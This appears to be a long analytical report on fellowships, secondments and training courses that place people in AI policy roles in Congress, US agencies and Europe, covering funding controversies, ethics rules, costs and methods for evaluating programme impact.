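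For 2026, TechCongress sought up to 20 fellows, half for Democratic offices and half for Republican ones. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists the 15 who took up posts. Eight work for Democrats, six for Republicans and one for the House Appropriations Committee as a whole.

Nine of the 15 have AI in their portfolios, usually alongside other subjects. Elizabeth Merrigan covers AI governance, online safety, data privacy and Senate modernisation for Senator Brian Schatz. Jeremy Yu works for Representative Julie Fedorchak on AI and energy, including permits and data centres. Someone who wants to spend a year on the risks of advanced AI would have to choose an office carefully, and might still spend much of the year on something else.

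Fellows report to a senior member of the office's staff, such as the legislative director. They research policy, brief members, write legislation, prepare hearings and build coalitions. TechCongress gives them an orientation before they start. In the second week of the 2026 orientation, two former fellows explained how they had worked on bills about algorithms and data privacy.

| Programme and level | Usual experience | Yearly rate of pay | Length |
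|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months |
| Horizon fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months |
| Horizon senior fellow | 12 years or more, with leadership | $190,000 or more | 12 months |
| TechCongress fellow | 2 to 6 years | $73,500 | 10 months |
| TechCongress senior fellow | 8 years or more | $96,750 | 12 months |

Horizon adds $17,000 for benefits and $3,000 for professional development. TechCongress pays up to $425 a month towards health insurance and gives fellows $500 for work clothes. Both help pay for moving. Horizon may renew a placement for a second term. It places junior fellows only at think tanks, so it is an indirect route into government for people early in their careers.

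The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run a congressional fellowship since 1973. Its basic arrangement is the same as Horizon's. An outside body chooses and pays a fellow, and a congressional office supervises the work for about a year. But scientific and engineering societies sponsor most of the AAAS congressional fellows, typically one or two each, so no single donor funds the whole group. The societies have their own interests, since many of them lobby Congress for research funding. AAAS fellows are mostly scientists with doctorates, while Horizon has also taken lawyers and historians.

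The programmes also have financial links. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page compiled from tax filings, shows that Horizon has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS.

### What fellows do next

Most fellows stay in public policy, but not always in the office that hosted them. By mid-2025, 30 of the 123 people TechCongress had placed (about 24 per cent) had become full-time congressional staff. According to TechCongress' *About Us*, more than two-thirds stay in the public sector.

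Horizon reports that over 90 per cent of its alumni moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. The charity evaluator Founders Pledge gave the figure as 100 per cent in its recommendation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, when fewer fellows had finished. Because "policy" could include think tanks, comparing Horizon's figure of over 90 per cent with two-thirds does not show which programme is better at keeping people in government.

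Congress has few posts to offer these fellows. A House office with 18 permanent staff has to lose someone or give up another post before it can keep a fellow. Many legislative jobs in the House also pay well below $130,000, so a Horizon fellow who stays may have to take a pay cut. An office that can get a new fellow every year also has less reason to pay for a permanent specialist. Each fellow then takes their knowledge with them, although Moore founded TechCongress because he thought Congress needed its own experts. Nathaniel Moran's decision to recruit an AI fellow for his own staff, which Irwin reported in October 2026, may be a better sign of lasting demand than another free placement.

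### Talos and the European route

The Talos Network runs the main European equivalent. It trains about 50 people a year through an eight-week online reading group with guest speakers, followed by a week in Brussels meeting officials, company staff and think tank directors. It then finds paid placements for the strongest fellows. Talos pays for these placements, which last four to six months, according to *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the hosts. Talos strongly prefers EU citizens because many of the jobs its fellows want require EU citizenship.

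Most Talos fellows do not go straight into government. Of the 13 hosts Talos names, 12 are think tanks or other nonprofits. The other is OECD.AI, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries. Some alumni later join government bodies, including the EU AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute. By Talos's count, 58 of the 83 people who completed the fellowship between 2022 and 2025 went on to jobs that contribute directly to advanced AI policy and safety.

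Funding partly explains the lack of government hosts. Most of Talos's money has come from Coefficient Giving, and Talos found that European government institutions can be sensitive about who pays for outside fellows. Some have internal or legal rules that stop them from accepting staff funded entirely by one American donor. Talos therefore asked other donors for €200,000 to fund government placements, enough for ten six-month junior ones at its estimate of €20,000 each.

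Other donors have been hard to find. Conrad's earlier appeal on a crowdfunding site, in *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, raised nothing. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute recommended a $129,000 grant, according to its *Talos Network* (2026). That helps diversify the budget, but the institute campaigns for AI regulation, so a cautious ministry might object to its money as well.

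Talos says it does not know how much the source of funding matters. Its early evidence suggests that diverse funding makes sensitive placements easier but is not decisive for every post. It is also unsure whether placements in government achieve more than those in think tanks.

Talos projected a budget of €2.5 million for 2026, or about €50,000 for each of 50 fellows. This covers placements, training, the Brussels week, the alumni network and a new programme for people with at least ten years' experience. Talos expects a 12-month senior placement to cost €50,000. Opportunities for Youth (2026) advertised a Talos programme for autumn 2026 that participants could combine with a full-time job, apart from a week in Brussels in October. This would suit senior professionals who cannot resign before finding out whether they can get a job in the field.

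### The dispute over outside funding

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were working on an inquiry into how to regulate AI led by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy who worked on AI or a closely related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI. His fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

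Critics complained that Open Philanthropy wanted Congress to concentrate on long-term risks from AI, which could distract it from rules that would restrain companies immediately. They also objected to the funder's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which stood to gain or lose from whatever Congress decided.

The criticism returned in late 2025, this time over export controls on advanced chips. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* pointed to two fellows whose profiles on Horizon's website mentioned such controls. One had worked for the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls. Both received offers to stay in government.

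The article also described Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a Horizon fellow and introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would give American customers priority over foreign buyers of the best chips. Senators then added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped write the GAIN AI Act.

Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors hold a wide range of views, and that hosts decide what fellows do. It says it does not screen applicants for ideology. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows doubted the case for export controls, and some have published essays against the most alarming claims about AI. The newspaper counted nine fellows whom Horizon had placed with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats.

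These articles show that fellows worked where their funders had strong interests, but not that any fellow changed a decision. Horizon's matching process would produce the same pattern without anyone changing their mind, because a fellow who cares about chips will approach senators who already want tighter controls, and those senators will want the fellow. But a senator with an extra specialist can write more letters and finish more bills. If funders pay mostly for specialists with one set of concerns, Congress will probably do more about those concerns, even if every fellow follows instructions.

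Horizon's best answer to this is the variety of its hosts and fellows, which outsiders can partly check. Party balance is only a rough test of that variety, because a Republican and a Democrat can both favour export controls, and Banks wrote letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about Nvidia's dealings with China.

### How independent are the funders?

TechCongress has stricter published rules about money than Horizon. It refuses corporate donations, caps each funder at 25 per cent of its budget and gives funders no say over which fellows it picks or where they work. It also avoids applicants with a narrow policy agenda. Civic Tech Field Guide's *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellowship* lists a Knight Foundation grant of $2.25 million in 2022. The grant probably covered several years, because spending it all in one year would have required a budget of at least $9 million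 to stay within the cap.

Horizon also refuses corporate and government money, according to the donor directory fundsforNGOs. But its funding is more concentrated. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which uses tax filings, found $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. The largest was $11.8 million, or 39 per cent of the total, from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures works closely with Coefficient Giving.

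Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which individuals give money to an intermediary and then recommend where it should go. The filings list the intermediary, not the original donor, so outsiders can't tell whether that 47 per cent came from many people or a few. Horizon could answer much of the criticism by publishing the names of its largest original donors, if they agreed.

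The 25 per cent limit mainly protects TechCongress from depending on any one donor, who could otherwise threaten to force the programme to close by withdrawing funding. A programme with many funders can still be biased if they all want the same thing.

### What the ethics rules allow

Both the Fortune and Washington Examiner articles trace the arrangement to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows federal agencies to exchange staff temporarily with state governments, universities and some nonprofits. But House and Senate rules are more relevant to fellows in members' offices.

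The House Ethics Committee requires a fellowship in a House office to be "primarily of educational benefit to the participant". An organisation with no ties to the office should run the programme and be willing to confirm in writing that it sponsors the fellow. Members and their staff may choose fellows, but the committee forbids them to raise money for a programme that places fellows in their own office.

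Under the House manual, an office should also avoid giving a fellow duties that would benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly, beyond what the fellow learns. The Senate has a similar rule. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that has followed these programmes for years, quotes both in *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*.

The rule clearly covers a chip company that pays a fellow who then drafts a chip subsidy. It is harder to apply to a nonprofit whose donor favours a policy for reasons other than profit. The House wording covers the sponsor, the fellow's employer and others with whom the fellow is affiliated, but does not mention the sponsor's donors. An office could reasonably conclude that a Horizon fellow may work on export controls, though a critic could reasonably call the result an indirect benefit.

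The programme's educational purpose is also in some tension with the work fellows do. TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* describes the programme as primarily educational, but TechCongress also advertises the chance to write legislation. Fellows learn by writing bills, so both descriptions can be true. But the more an office depends on a fellow's work, the more the fellow resembles an employee whose salary someone else pays.

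Disclosure is weaker in the House than in the Senate, where supervisors must tell the Ethics Committee who pays each fellow and how much. POGO's *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* found that the House had no way to track which organisations were paying for fellows or how often. It also found at least two apparent conflicts of interest in the Senate's records. Disclosure does not prevent such conflicts, but POGO could not have found these without the records.

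Tim Stretton of POGO called Horizon's placements a conflict of interest and described them as the AI industry putting its own staff into Congress. That description fits a company's fellowship better than Horizon, which takes no corporate money, but his concern about funders with an interest in the policy does not depend on it. POGO accepts that fellowships can help fellows and understaffed offices when Congress follows its rules, and has asked for safeguards instead of a ban.

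Without waiting for a new rule, a House office could publish each fellow's name, sponsor and subjects, and ask whether the fellow owns shares in AI companies or plans to return to a former employer. That would have helped in Blumenthal's case, where the fellow's previous employer was OpenAI. TechCongress already publishes its fellows' offices and subjects.

### Industry has more money and other ways in

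Horizon's recorded grants average about $10 million a year. In 2022, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying, according to Lazzaro, and industry spending on AI has grown since. Industry groups also sponsor congressional fellows, as POGO points out, so companies can use both lobbying and fellowships.

The difference in spending does not settle the dispute, because one fellow on the right committee could have more influence than several lobbyists. A fellow attends the office's own meetings, hears what the member is worried about and may write the first draft of a bill, while a lobbyist has to ask for a meeting, and everyone there knows who the client is.

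Lobbyists also have to file public reports naming their clients, so anyone can look up which companies lobbied on an AI bill. The House has no equivalent record for outside-funded fellows. But removing the fellows would not make Congress independent, because offices would have fewer people able to check what lobbyists told them, at least until Congress paid for more staff of its own.

### Secondments

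In a secondment, a person keeps their original job while working for another organisation under an agreement between the two employers. The agreement normally settles who pays, who manages the work, what information the person may take back and when they return. The host gets someone with proven skills, and the person takes less risk than a fellow because they have a job to go back to.

GovAI arranges secondments for its research scholars, who hold one-year visiting posts, if they want direct policy experience. It seconded more staff in 2025, either part-time or full-time. Hosts included the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for AI policy, and the OECD, where two people supported the Strategic Foresight Unit. GovAI does not report how many people went to the department, how long they stayed or who paid them.

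These secondments are hard to get because they are open only to people GovAI has already hired. GovAI supported 15 scholars in 2025 and planned to support 18 to 20 in 2026. The scholars are researchers, so the scheme does little for operations managers or campaigners. Other nonprofits could offer similar secondments to non-research staff. For example, a programme manager at a think tank could spend six months helping a new testing body set up its hiring, and would return knowing how civil servants recruit.

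Lending staff also has drawbacks for the employer. A think tank with 20 people that lends one of them full-time for a year loses 5 per cent of its workforce, and the person may decide to stay with the host. An employer whose aims include strengthening government might welcome that, but one with a deadline to meet might refuse the request. Part-time secondments reduce the lost staff time, but officials move quickly, and someone who is absent three days a week can miss an important meeting.

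Outside funding raises the same questions here as in Congress. GovAI's donors include Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and its researchers have published proposals for a British AI regulator. A secondee from GovAI could advise the department's officials on a colleague's proposal. The department can limit this conflict of interest by giving the secondee other work or by having a permanent official judge any proposal from GovAI.

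Governments can also take someone on for a single task. GovAI's Markus Anderljung, for example, served as a vice-chair while experts drew up the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. This brings in senior people who would not leave their jobs for a year, but few newcomers get their start this way.

### Courses for people already in post

Training existing officials avoids most recruitment problems. These officials have already met the citizenship rules, passed any clearance they need and learned how their office works. They lack knowledge of AI, but that is quicker to teach.

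GovAI first tried a remote policy programme in 2023 and ran an improved version in 2025. It lasted 12 weeks and combined reading, workshops and seminars, which people could fit around a job or a degree. Sixteen people completed it, and 90 per cent of those who answered the survey said they would strongly recommend it. This shows that participants liked the course, but not whether it changed their work.

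The autumn 2026 version was for people in American policy. GovAI accepted staff from Congress and the executive branch, including interns, fellows and military personnel, as well as think tank researchers. Applicants did not need to be working on AI already. GovAI preferred people in the Washington area, but participants could attend remotely with their cameras on.

The course ran for 12 weeks from early September and took five hours a week. Participants spent three hours on readings or podcasts, then two hours in an evening session with discussion and a guest expert. They covered how companies build general-purpose AI, the chips and energy it needs, its effects on the economy and national security, and proposals for regulating it. To list the course on a CV, participants had to attend at least nine of the 12 sessions, write a short memo or opinion article and pass an oral exam.

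The exam makes the certificate more useful to employers than a record of attendance. The workload is realistic for a busy official, but congressional staff often work late when the House or Senate is voting, so the limit of three missed sessions is tight for them in the autumn.

GovAI offered participants a free meal worth up to $20 and told them to ask their ethics office whether they could accept it. Executive branch employees can generally accept gifts worth up to $20 at a time from one source, but no more than $50 in a year. Twelve $20 dinners would cost $240, so an official without another exemption could accept only two a year. Participants could also pay for their own meal or go without.

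Courses can also influence what officials think, even though no outsider joins the office. The R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, a six-week programme for congressional staff, openly takes a "market-oriented" view. Georgetown's McCourt School's *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship*, also six weeks long, concentrates on whether laws work once agencies carry them out, and began with money from the Hewlett and Packard foundations. Stanford held a three-day course for congressional staff in August 2026, and the course booklet, Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues for more public funding of academic research. Officials who take two courses will get a fairer picture if the sponsors are different.

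A staff member who wants to produce something longer could try GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*. It paid $21,000 for three months of supervised research, and GovAI was willing to arrange part-time places at reduced pay for people who worked in government offices or Washington think tanks. They would still need their office's approval for the outside income, which may be difficult for some officials to get.

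### How the routes compare

| Route | Speed | Who pays | Who can apply | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | About ten months from deadline to start | Horizon's donors | Technology specialists | Over 90% in policy or government jobs |
| TechCongress | Apply in summer, start in January | Foundations and other non-corporate donors | US citizens and some immigrants who arrived as children | 30 of 123 joined congressional staff |
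| Talos | Eight-week course and Brussels week first | Mostly Coefficient Giving | Mainly EU citizens | 58 of 83 work on AI policy or safety |
| GovAI secondment | After joining GovAI | Not published | GovAI's scholars and staff | Not published |
| GovAI US course | Alongside a current job | GovAI | Officials and think tank staff | Not published |

Placements are the most expensive route. A Horizon fellow costs up to $153,000 for 12 months, counting salary, benefits, professional development and moving costs. A TechCongress senior fellow costs up to about $108,000. Neither figure includes the cost of the staff who select, train and support the fellows. A course costs far less per participant because nobody has to pay the participants a salary.

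A funder's choice depends on what the government office lacks. If no one there understands AI and there is no vacancy, a placement is probably the only quick way to add that expertise. If a capable policy adviser has just been assigned AI, 60 hours of teaching could do nearly as much good as a placement, and the adviser is more likely than someone on a placement to still be there in two years. Secondments are most useful for specific, time-limited technical tasks.

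Direct employment by the office gives the most independence, but the office has to fund the salary. Among the externally funded routes, TechCongress has the strongest published safeguard against donor influence, a limit on each donor's contribution. Officials who take a course stay on the public payroll, though whoever chooses the reading list could still influence them.

### One applicant's choice

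Suppose a 40-year-old woman has worked in hospital information security for 14 years and now manages a team of 12 in Ohio. She earns $160,000 and has two children. She is an American citizen but has never held a security clearance or worked in government. She wants to help write rules for advanced AI and would like to stay in government afterwards.

She can rule out several routes quickly. GovAI's American course is only for people already in government or think tanks. Her hospital has no reason to lend her to an agency, and she would have to become a GovAI scholar before she could get a GovAI secondment. Talos mainly serves Europeans. Her knowledge of security would help her apply for Horizon's rapid fellowship, but it is for people who can contribute from the first day, and competitors with clearances and government experience would have an advantage.

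That leaves Horizon's main fellowship and TechCongress. If her family stays in Ohio and she rents a flat in Washington for $2,500 a month, her rent would be $30,000 for the year.

| Option | Change in salary | After rent |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon senior fellow | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Horizon fellow | −$30,000 | −$60,000 |
| TechCongress senior fellow | −$63,250 | −$93,250 |

These figures ignore tax, benefits and travel home. The main uncertainty is whether Horizon would count managing 12 people as the "extensive leadership experience" it expects of senior fellows. She should ask before applying, because the answer makes a $60,000 difference to her.

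Horizon would also let her train from Ohio in the evenings and resign only after an office had made her an offer. If she found the memos dull or no suitable office wanted her, she would still have her job.

She also has to choose between Congress, the executive branch and a think tank when she applies to Horizon. She could work most directly on new laws in Congress. But a fellowship lasts a year and she wants to stay, so her salary in the next job matters more than her salary as a fellow. Senior specialists in federal agencies can earn more than $190,000, while few jobs in a House member's office would match her present pay. An agency that tests models or protects them from theft would also make better use of her security experience. However, she might carry out rules more than write them there, and a clearance could delay her start.

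Relying on one application would be a mistake. Horizon also runs a part-time, virtual Career Accelerator from September to May. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) describes it as open to mid-career professionals who need money and contacts during a career change lasting three to 12 months. She could apply for it in June and for the full fellowship in August, then try some policy work from home in the autumn while Horizon considered her fellowship application. Horizon directs people who mainly want a full-time placement to the fellowship, so she should ask first whether she may apply for both. If Horizon offered her only the lower grade in November, she could decline, finish the accelerator and look for a permanent agency post directly, without spending a year away from her family at a loss.

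## How to measure whether a programme works

Programmes usually advertise their placement rate, the share of graduates who later work in the field. GovAI reports that about 60 per cent of its former fellows hold longer-term jobs in AI governance a year after finishing. MATS, which mainly trains technical researchers, told applicants that 80 per cent of the alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. The higher figure doesn't show that MATS is better at finding people jobs, because the two organisations count different kinds of work at different times after graduation.

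### What the two placement rates count

GovAI counts only longer-term roles in AI governance. Most of its other alumni are in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, which for GovAI include the rest of AI safety. A job on a technical safety team therefore counts towards MATS's rate but not GovAI's. GovAI also measures its alumni a year after they finish, whereas MATS combines people who finished recently with people who finished years ago. In its call for summer 2026, MATS gave the same 80 per cent without limiting it to people who graduated before 2025. About three-quarters of its fellows stay on for a funded extension of six to 12 months, and MATS does not say whether it counts them as working in the field.

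An earlier survey by MATS shows how much the definition matters. Of the 72 alumni who replied in 2024, 78 per cent were working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. This included 49 per cent who had a job or internship in alignment and 29 per cent who were researching independently, which GovAI might not count as a longer-term role.

The 72 alumni who replied were 46 per cent of the total. If none of the others worked on alignment, the true rate was 36 per cent, and if all of them did, it was 90 per cent. MATS said it was also looking up where each person worked, which avoids the problem of missing replies, and its later figure of 80 per cent may rest on that search. Żurek writes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that less prestigious fellowships, especially short or remote ones, may well have lower rates.

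GovAI's 60 per cent figure is for research fellows. GovAI cannot calculate a one-year rate for the first fellows on its applied track until late August 2027.

### Strong applicants often succeed anyway

GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 in 2024. It hosted 81 fellows according to the main text of its annual report, or 74 according to the director's opening note. Either way, fewer than one application in 200 led to a place.

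People admitted despite those odds tend to be able and determined. If GovAI had given them a desk for three months and taught them nothing, many would probably still have found work in AI governance within a year. A high placement rate may therefore mostly reflect whom a programme admits. In the MATS survey, 30 per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) argues that people this motivated were the most likely to enter the field without help.

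Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, checked what 17 training and placement programmes publish, including MATS, BlueDot Impact, Talos and Horizon. None had published a comparison of participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Two gave the response rate for their surveys, one gave a full cost per outcome, and none had defined success before a cohort started. Funders may know more than the public. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results.

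A placement rate can be far higher than a programme's real effect. AI Safety Camp, for example, puts newcomers into small research teams for a few weeks. Holton and Yagudin assessed it in 2024 at the organisers' request. Of the 24 former participants who answered their survey, 71 per cent worked on AI safety or had a side project in it. Holton and Yagudin then traced the careers of 101 participants and found 21 who had first published on AI after the camp. Excluding those who already had relevant research experience, they found eight whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. They estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of participants became researchers because of the camp, but they had no comparison group and had to judge each career individually. Yagudin had also attended the camp.

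### Counterfactual impact and displacement

A programme's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. To estimate this for a placement, an evaluator has to ask whether the graduate would have found a similar job anyway, and whether the employer would otherwise have hired somebody equally good. Displacement happens when a graduate takes a job that another able person would have filled, so the graduate benefits but the field gains no capable staff.

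Displacement is often partial. The runner-up might have been slightly worse at the job, in which case the employer gains a little. The runner-up might also take a post elsewhere that would have stayed empty, so the field gains a person.

Graduates displace fewer people when good candidates are scarce. A fellowship graduate who gets a research post that dozens of qualified people applied for probably displaces someone nearly as good. But if a think tank has spent six months failing to find a head of operations, a graduate who can do the job displaces no one. An applied track could therefore add more people to the field than a research fellowship, even with a lower placement rate, if its graduates can fill the posts that employers find hardest to fill.

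How a programme helps also matters. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 people credited it with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. New skills let people do work they could not do before, while a stronger CV may only move someone ahead of equally able applicants, though it can also help employers find good people faster. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound on its impact, because successful alumni are more likely to reply.

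Animal Advocacy Careers (2022), which helps people find work at animal charities, combines both parts of the problem in one measure. One unit is roughly the value of a top candidate appearing out of nowhere and taking an average job at such a charity. It interviewed people who had found jobs after its online course and estimated that the course had produced five units. The estimate relies on judgement, but making it requires the organisers to consider displacement, which a placement rate doesn't measure.

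### What an additional placement costs

Suppose a programme like GovAI's applied track has 20 fellows and pays each £12,000, or £240,000 in total. Two managers each spend half a year on selection, support and career advice, at a cost of £60,000 each including taxes. Fellows and staff together cost £360,000. GovAI spent about 60 per cent of its 2025 budget on staff costs, including fellows' pay, and the rest on offices, events, travel and contractors. If the programme's budget were split the same way, it would cost £600,000, or £30,000 per fellow.

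This estimate is rough because it includes GovAI's 2025 spending on fitting out a new office, which makes it too high, but leaves out mentors' time, which makes it too low. The stipend is a poor guide to the full cost. MATS, for example, offered its summer 2026 fellows a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals, travel and a research manager on top of a $15,000 stipend.

A year later, 12 of the 20 fellows work in AI governance. If eight would have done so anyway, and the fellows displaced nobody, the programme has added four placements at £150,000 each. A funder who divided the full cost by all 12 placements would get £50,000, and one who counted only the stipends would get £20,000.

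Adjusted for displacement, the number of additional placements is the number of fellows, times the gap between the two rates, times the share of the resulting placements that did not displace an equally good candidate.

| Placed | Would have been placed anyway | Share displacing someone | Additional placements | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | None | 8 | £75,000 |
| 60% | 40% | None | 4 | £150,000 |
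| 60% | 40% | Half | 2 | £300,000 |
| 60% | 50% | None | 2 | £300,000 |
| 80% | 70% | None | 2 | £300,000 |
| 60% | 60% | None | 0 | No additional placements |

The programme that places 80 per cent of its fellows is worse value than the programme in the second row, because more of its fellows would have succeeded without it. The share who would have found jobs anyway affects the cost of each additional placement more than the budget does. If that share rises from 40 to 50 per cent, the cost doubles, while cutting the budget by a fifth lowers it by only a fifth, or £30,000.

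Holton and Yagudin found a similarly wide range for AI Safety Camp, from $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher. They got the low figure by assuming that the camp spends $60,000 a year and turns 10 per cent of about 100 participants into researchers, and the high figure by assuming $300,000 and 5 per cent.

Whether £150,000 per person is a good price depends on how long people stay in the field. The programme has paid £30,000 for each extra year of work if all four stay for five years, and £150,000 if they leave after one, not counting the salaries their employers pay.

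A programme can also help people start sooner. Kidd says this is the main aim of MATS, which does not try to be the only reason its alumni enter the field. In the example, if the programme helped the other eight start six months earlier, it would add four years of work to the 20 that the additional people provide. If only work in the next two years counted, the additional people would provide eight years, and the four years from earlier starts would be a third of the total.

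### Comparing fellows with people who nearly got in

Most programmes score their applicants, so organisers can estimate how many fellows would have found jobs anyway by comparing people just above the cut-off with those just below it. Thomas-Walters suggests looking up both groups 18 months after the decision, mostly through public profiles, and counting how many work full time on AI safety. If 60 per cent of the accepted group do, compared with 40 per cent of the rejected group, the programme probably caused most of the 20-point gap.

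Small differences in scores are mostly noise. In one set of ratings that Thomas-Walters cites, a senior researcher assessed the promise of 60 junior researchers and later revised the ratings. The changes averaged close to zero, but their standard deviation was 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The senior researcher had first rated the two people who turned out strongest as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

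A more careful version, called regression discontinuity, uses applicants over a wider range of scores. The evaluator fits a line relating outcomes to scores on each side of the cut-off, then measures the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. The slopes account for the tendency of higher-scoring applicants to do better with or without the programme.

Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* describes how the organisation, which helps British teenagers explore how to do good with their careers, evaluated a 2023 residential fellowship. Three months afterwards, Leaf compared people it had accepted with people it had narrowly rejected, adjusting for differences between them. It found some positive changes, but fewer than it had hoped for given the cost, and it put residential programmes aside indefinitely. It then expanded its online courses, which it judged mainly by application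 numbers, participants' engagement and what they reported about their plans. The courses were much cheaper, but Leaf held them to a lower standard of evidence than the programme they replaced.

Future Academy, a career programme connected to effective altruism, tried to follow up with its top 30 rejected applicants. Only 14 replied, and ten of them had done nothing similar since. This suggests many of the top rejected applicants had not found a substitute, but data on the other 16 could easily change that conclusion. Public career records would have supplied some of the missing information.

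Neither programme trained policy staff, and the 17 without a published comparison group include Horizon and Talos, which do.

Some applicants who narrowly miss a place apply again, and others join a different fellowship. About 26 per cent of applicants to MATS for summer 2026 had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Comparing fellows with these near misses therefore measures how much better one programme is than the next best option, which helps a funder choose between programmes but understates what fellowships achieve together.

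Exceptions to the cut-off also complicate the analysis. In the same round, MATS advanced 14 applicants to the final stage because of their excellent coding test results, although their main scores were below the cut-off. Mentors later ranked five of these 14 as suitable, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced in the normal way, according to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* An evaluator would need to identify applicants advanced by exception and analyse them separately.

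Comparing fellows with narrowly rejected applicants mainly measures the effect on the last people admitted. A programme might achieve most of its impact through two or three exceptional fellows, and no narrowly rejected applicant is comparable to them. But exceptional people are also the most likely to find a good job without help, so their success is weak evidence that the programme works.

Applicants gave their information for selection, not for research on their careers. Organisers can ask future applicants for permission on the application form. For past applicants, Thomas-Walters recommends asking for fresh consent or documenting a legal basis for the research.

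### Choosing at random among equal candidates

A lottery gives a cleaner comparison because only chance determines who is in each group. A programme with 20 places could admit its ten best applicants, draw the other ten from the next 20, and then compare the ten who won the draw with the ten who lost. Organisers should tell applicants about the draw in advance and enter only people a mentor would be happy to supervise.

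Kidd objects that if advanced AI is only a few years away, a programme should not accept even slightly weaker fellows, particularly for its best mentors. How much a draw would weaken a cohort depends on how well the scores predict performance. Over two years, Yale EA, a student effective altruism group, found no evidence that its interview scores predicted how engaged its fellows became. LSE EA found that its scores moderately predicted engagement in a similar fellowship, although applicants with high writing scores became less engaged. Neither result supports drawing lots among all applicants, since scores can still separate strong candidates from weak ones. But a draw among people with nearly equal scores would probably do little harm.

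Two trials by Animal Advocacy Careers show that random assignment is practical, at least for smaller career support services. One tested advice calls of about an hour and the other a nine-week online course. The organisation registered its plans in advance but had some methodological difficulties, and *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* reports only tentative evidence of positive effects. A three-month fellowship costs far more per person, which makes a trial harder to run but its results more valuable.

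### Asking employers

Employers can help a programme measure displacement because they know who else applied for the jobs that its fellows took. Comparing fellows with narrowly rejected applicants does not provide this information. When a graduate is hired, the programme could ask the employer what it would have done if that person had not applied. The employer might have hired the runner-up, searched for longer or left the post empty. Few organisations have tried anything similar, though 80,000 Hours has reported 15 cases in which it suggested someone whom the employer was not otherwise considering and the employer hired them.

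Employers should answer questions about a hire soon after making it, while they still remember the other candidates. They may exaggerate how much better their choice was than the runner-up, since few people like to admit that a hire made little difference. Asking how many other finalists met the requirements would give a more reliable answer than asking how good the graduate was.

In a second conversation after six to 12 months, the manager could rate the graduate's performance against that of other people hired for similar work, using the same questions for everyone. For an events manager, the questions might cover budgets, deadlines and whether the right people came. The ratings would show whether graduates are well prepared, but not whether the programme taught them those skills.

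### Following people for several years

Measuring outcomes only once, after one year, can make a temporary difference look permanent. Suppose 60 per cent of fellows and 40 per cent of applicants who narrowly missed selection work in the field after one year, but 60 per cent of both groups do after three. The programme helped people enter the field sooner but did not increase the number who entered. If the gap is still 20 points after three years, the programme probably did increase that number.

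GovAI recently built its first comprehensive database of what its alumni did after their programmes, and plans to use it to improve selection and career support. If GovAI added applicants who narrowly missed a place and consented to be included, it could also use the database to measure impact.

A programme for non-research staff also needs a definition of success that suits them. Organisers could count participants who are paid to work at least half time on AI governance, in a post lasting at least a year, and record separately whether it is a non-research job. Requiring full-time work on AI safety would exclude a civil servant who spends half the week on AI regulation, and counting publications would miss nearly everyone. Organisers should write the definition down before the cohort starts, so that nobody can later choose whichever definition gives the best result.

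### What a small pilot can show

Twenty fellows are too few to measure an effect precisely. If 12 of 20 fellows and eight of 20 applicants who narrowly missed a place found jobs, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly minus 10 to plus 50. The programme might have added ten placements or none. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true 20-point difference, an evaluator would need about 95 people in each group, or nearly five cohorts of 20. Similar programmes could reach that number sooner by agreeing on what counts as a placement and pooling their data.

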